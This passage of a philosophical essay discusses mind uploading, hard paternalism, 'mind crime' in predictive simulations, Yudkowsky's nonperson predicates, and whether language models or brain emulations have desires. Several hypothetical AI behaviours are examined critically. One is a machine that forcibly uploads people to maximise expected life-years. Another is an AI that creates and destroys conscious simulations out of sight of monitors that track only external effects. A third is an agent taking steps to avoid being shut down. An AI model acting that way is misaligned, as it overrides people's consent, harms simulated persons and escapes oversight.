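A person's past choices give almost no guidance on whether they would regard uploading as death. Sofia has worn a seat belt all her life, which protected her body and her memories equally. Every precaution she ever took fits both the bodily view and the psychological one, because she never had to choose between protecting her body and protecting her memories. A system that claimed to infer her view of uploading from this ordinary behaviour would be supplying the view itself. A subscription to have her brain frozen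 after death would be some evidence, but few people have one.

Reflection may not help either, since philosophers who have thought about identity for years still disagree. One simulated Sofia might read Parfit first and accept the scan, while another reads Williams first and refuses it. If the simulations reach different answers, the system should not do anything as final as destroying her brain. Even if they all agreed with Parfit, the actual Sofia would still have to consent to the scan, because she would bear the loss if Parfit were wrong.

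A soft paternalist could stop Sofia from walking into a destructive scanner that she took for an ordinary one. A hard paternalist might go further and upload people for their own good, and a simple calculation shows how little might persuade a machine to do it. Let p be the machine's confidence that an upload preserves the person. Sofia has half a year left, and suppose that her upload would run for 60 years. Uploading gives her more expected life if

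p × 60 > 0.5,

which holds whenever p is above about 0.8%. For a dying woman who wants to take the chance, that is a perfectly sensible bet. For a healthy person with 40 years left, p must be above 67%. But if uploads can run for 10,000 years, the threshold for the healthy person falls to 0.4%. A machine that maximised expected years of life would then upload everyone, by force if necessary, on a theory that it considered almost certainly false.

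The sum also assumes that p is the probability of something. If Henrik knows all the facts and still doesn't care about his upload, the machine has multiplied 10,000 years by the chance that he ought to want them, and there may be no such probability to estimate.

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that perhaps everyone will one day be uploaded "whether they like it or not". He gave this as an example of how even a good future might horrify us, not as a proposal. Another of his examples was interracial marriage, but an abolitionist who recoiled from other people's marriages lost nothing himself when the law allowed them. If a machine uploads a woman by force, she loses her body and, on the bodily view, her life, so she is objecting to what happens to her rather than to how strangers will live after her.

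Yudkowsky once thought that nobody should ever affect a mind without its owner's consent. By 2004 he was no longer sure, but he conceded that if the libertarians were right, he was wrong to design a system that allowed coercion. Compulsory uploading is a good reason to return to his earlier view, at least for acts that many reasonable people would regard as killing. Even Iceman's CelestAI has to get people's agreement before uploading them.

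### When a prediction might be a person

A machine might also copy a mind unintentionally while predicting someone. Suppose that a sufficiently detailed emulation of Sofia's brain would be a person. To forecast her decision very accurately, a system might build a model that does everything her brain does while she decides. Whatever its purpose, that model would also be a person, and it would want to live because Sofia does. When the system cleared the model from memory after making the forecast, it would kill that person against their wishes.

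Nick Bostrom called this kind of wrong "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them once they are no longer useful, much as scientists do with laboratory rats. This could all happen inside a computer, so safeguards that monitor only an AI's effects on the outside world would miss it.

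This worry is most serious for reflective wishes. A system might learn what Nadia would want by simulating her through a week of thought twenty times. If each simulation were a person, the system would have created and ended twenty people. Yudkowsky's account of the ideal is more demanding. He wrote that an extrapolation approximates giving someone new knowledge, having her think for a year, or seeing what she believes after growing up for fifty years, which would be most of a lifetime if simulated in detail.

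In Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), some civilisations reason that ending a simulation instantly and painlessly wouldn't matter, because the simulated people had no warning and existed only for a purpose. This is close to Epicurus's argument, and Nagel's reply applies to it. A simulated Nadia who would have gone on to enjoy years of life loses them whether or not she sees the end coming. Most of Banks's civilisations either avoid creating such people or plan from the start to leave them running. Storing a simulation instead of erasing it would be less demanding, and a later system could restart it, but the person gains very little if that never happens.

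### How much detail a prediction needs

Yudkowsky replied in 2004 that predictions can be approximate. He can imagine what a friend would say without creating a second friend in his head. He also argued that perfect prediction of people is impossible because quantum events make their futures diverge. In his view, a system should look for conclusions it can predict with reasonable confidence and report how uncertain it is about the rest.

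Yudkowsky admitted that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately a system could predict an individual, though it might still predict groups. A system could be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something without predicting any one person's view. That helps someone designing a policy for a planet, but it's little use to a doctor with one patient. He also worried that coarse models might be systematically wrong or might fail on particular moral questions, including which simulations are sentient, and he suggested asking him again in a year.

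Four years later, in an essay called "Nonperson Predicates", he proposed a test for models. Let N(m) be 0 or 1 for each model m that a system might run. The rule is that

N(m) = 1 whenever m is a person,

while N(m) may be either 0 or 1 when m is not. A 0 therefore guarantees that running the model creates nobody, and a 1 means only that the test can't rule it out. A system that runs nothing but models with a 0 can't commit mind crime. The test may wrongly reject any number of harmless models, but it must never clear a person.

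The proposal is appealing because nobody has to say exactly where persons begin. A test that flagged every process as a possible person would be safe but useless. A better test might clear a table that links a patient's age and diagnosis to the treatments similar patients choose. Clearing a detailed model of one woman's reasoning is harder, because the designers need some confidence about what makes a process a person. They could clear a model that is a person and never find out.

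Restricting a system to models that pass may make its best predictions less accurate, but the loss may be small. Suppose Maria, asked about a ventilator on different days, would give her usual answer 80% of the time, and nothing the system can measure shows which days are the exceptions. Even a model of every neuron could then predict her answer on a given day at most 80% of the time, so a coarse model that is right 78% of the time is at most two percentage points less accurate. And when a coarse model leaves real doubt about a patient who can't answer, doctors can keep her alive and ask her later instead of building a more detailed model.

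Detailed simulation would help most where there is least evidence. Data on other patients can help predict what Maria will say next week, but no records exist of what people conclude after fifty years of undisturbed thought. To find out, a system might have to run the thinking itself. If the only way to learn someone's most reflective wish is to create a person and then dispose of her, the system should go without the answer, because a wish that nobody has yet formed can't justify frustrating her actual wish not to die.

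### Language models and brain emulations

Existing preference predictors, including those built on language models, are far from doing any of this, and nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but the map isn't yet a working emulation. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

A language model trained on Sofia's messages might write "I want to live" because she often wrote it. The sentence is evidence about Sofia, but it is poor evidence that the model wants anything, since the same training on another woman's messages would have produced a different sentence. An emulation of Sofia's brain would say the same words because it would reproduce the process that leads her to say them. If that process is enough for wanting and feeling, the emulation wants and feels too. Anyone who thinks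 minds need living tissue will deny that either one wants or feels anything, but it is consistent to take the emulation very seriously and the language model much less so.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has questioned whether a being needs conscious experience to matter morally. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he sets out an argument that he finds interesting but doesn't quite accept in its simplest form. The argument starts from the premise that anything that can be harmed or benefited deserves some moral concern. On one influential theory, fulfilling a being's desires benefits it. So if something can have desires without conscious experience, it may deserve moral concern.

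Whether an AI agent can have desires depends on what a desire is. If it is only a tendency to act in ways that one believes will bring something about, then an AI agent can have desires, and perhaps a company can too. Mogensen thinks that the desires that matter for welfare involve a positive emotion. Someone who drags himself to a dull meeting is motivated to go, but not by the kind of desire that makes going good for him. This raises the question of whether an emotion can be unconscious. Mogensen describes a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles an hour, and who may realise only afterwards that he was terrified and screaming. But the driver is conscious, as Mogensen's interviewer points out. Even if he had an emotion he didn't experience, it wouldn't follow that something with no experience at all could have one.

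If Mogensen's argument works, a nonperson test based only on consciousness could clear models that still deserve some concern. But the argument wouldn't show that a model of a patient wants to survive. A program that outputs a 90% forecast and stops does nothing to keep itself running, so it has no desire to live even in the weakest sense. It would be harder to decide whether a long-running agent that took steps to avoid being shut down has such a desire.

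Language models also raise the problem of identity. If anything in them could die, it isn't clear whether it would be the conversation, the character or the trained model. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that a chatbot gives users the illusion of one companion who persists through a conversation, when different computers in different places may produce successive replies. Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain in its constitution for the model. The company has also committed to keep the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of the models it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. This is an inexpensive precaution if the trained model is what matters, but it doesn't preserve a conversation that someone has deleted.

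The system that forecasts Maria's choices has a model of her too. If the model is a program like today's, she can have it erased whenever she likes, and her doctors don't need to worry that they are ending a second Maria. That would change if its makers replaced it with an emulation detailed enough to share her wish to live. Maria could still forbid anyone to use the emulation for predictions, but she couldn't consent to its deletion on its behalf, just as Sofia's first upload couldn't consent to the deletion of the second.
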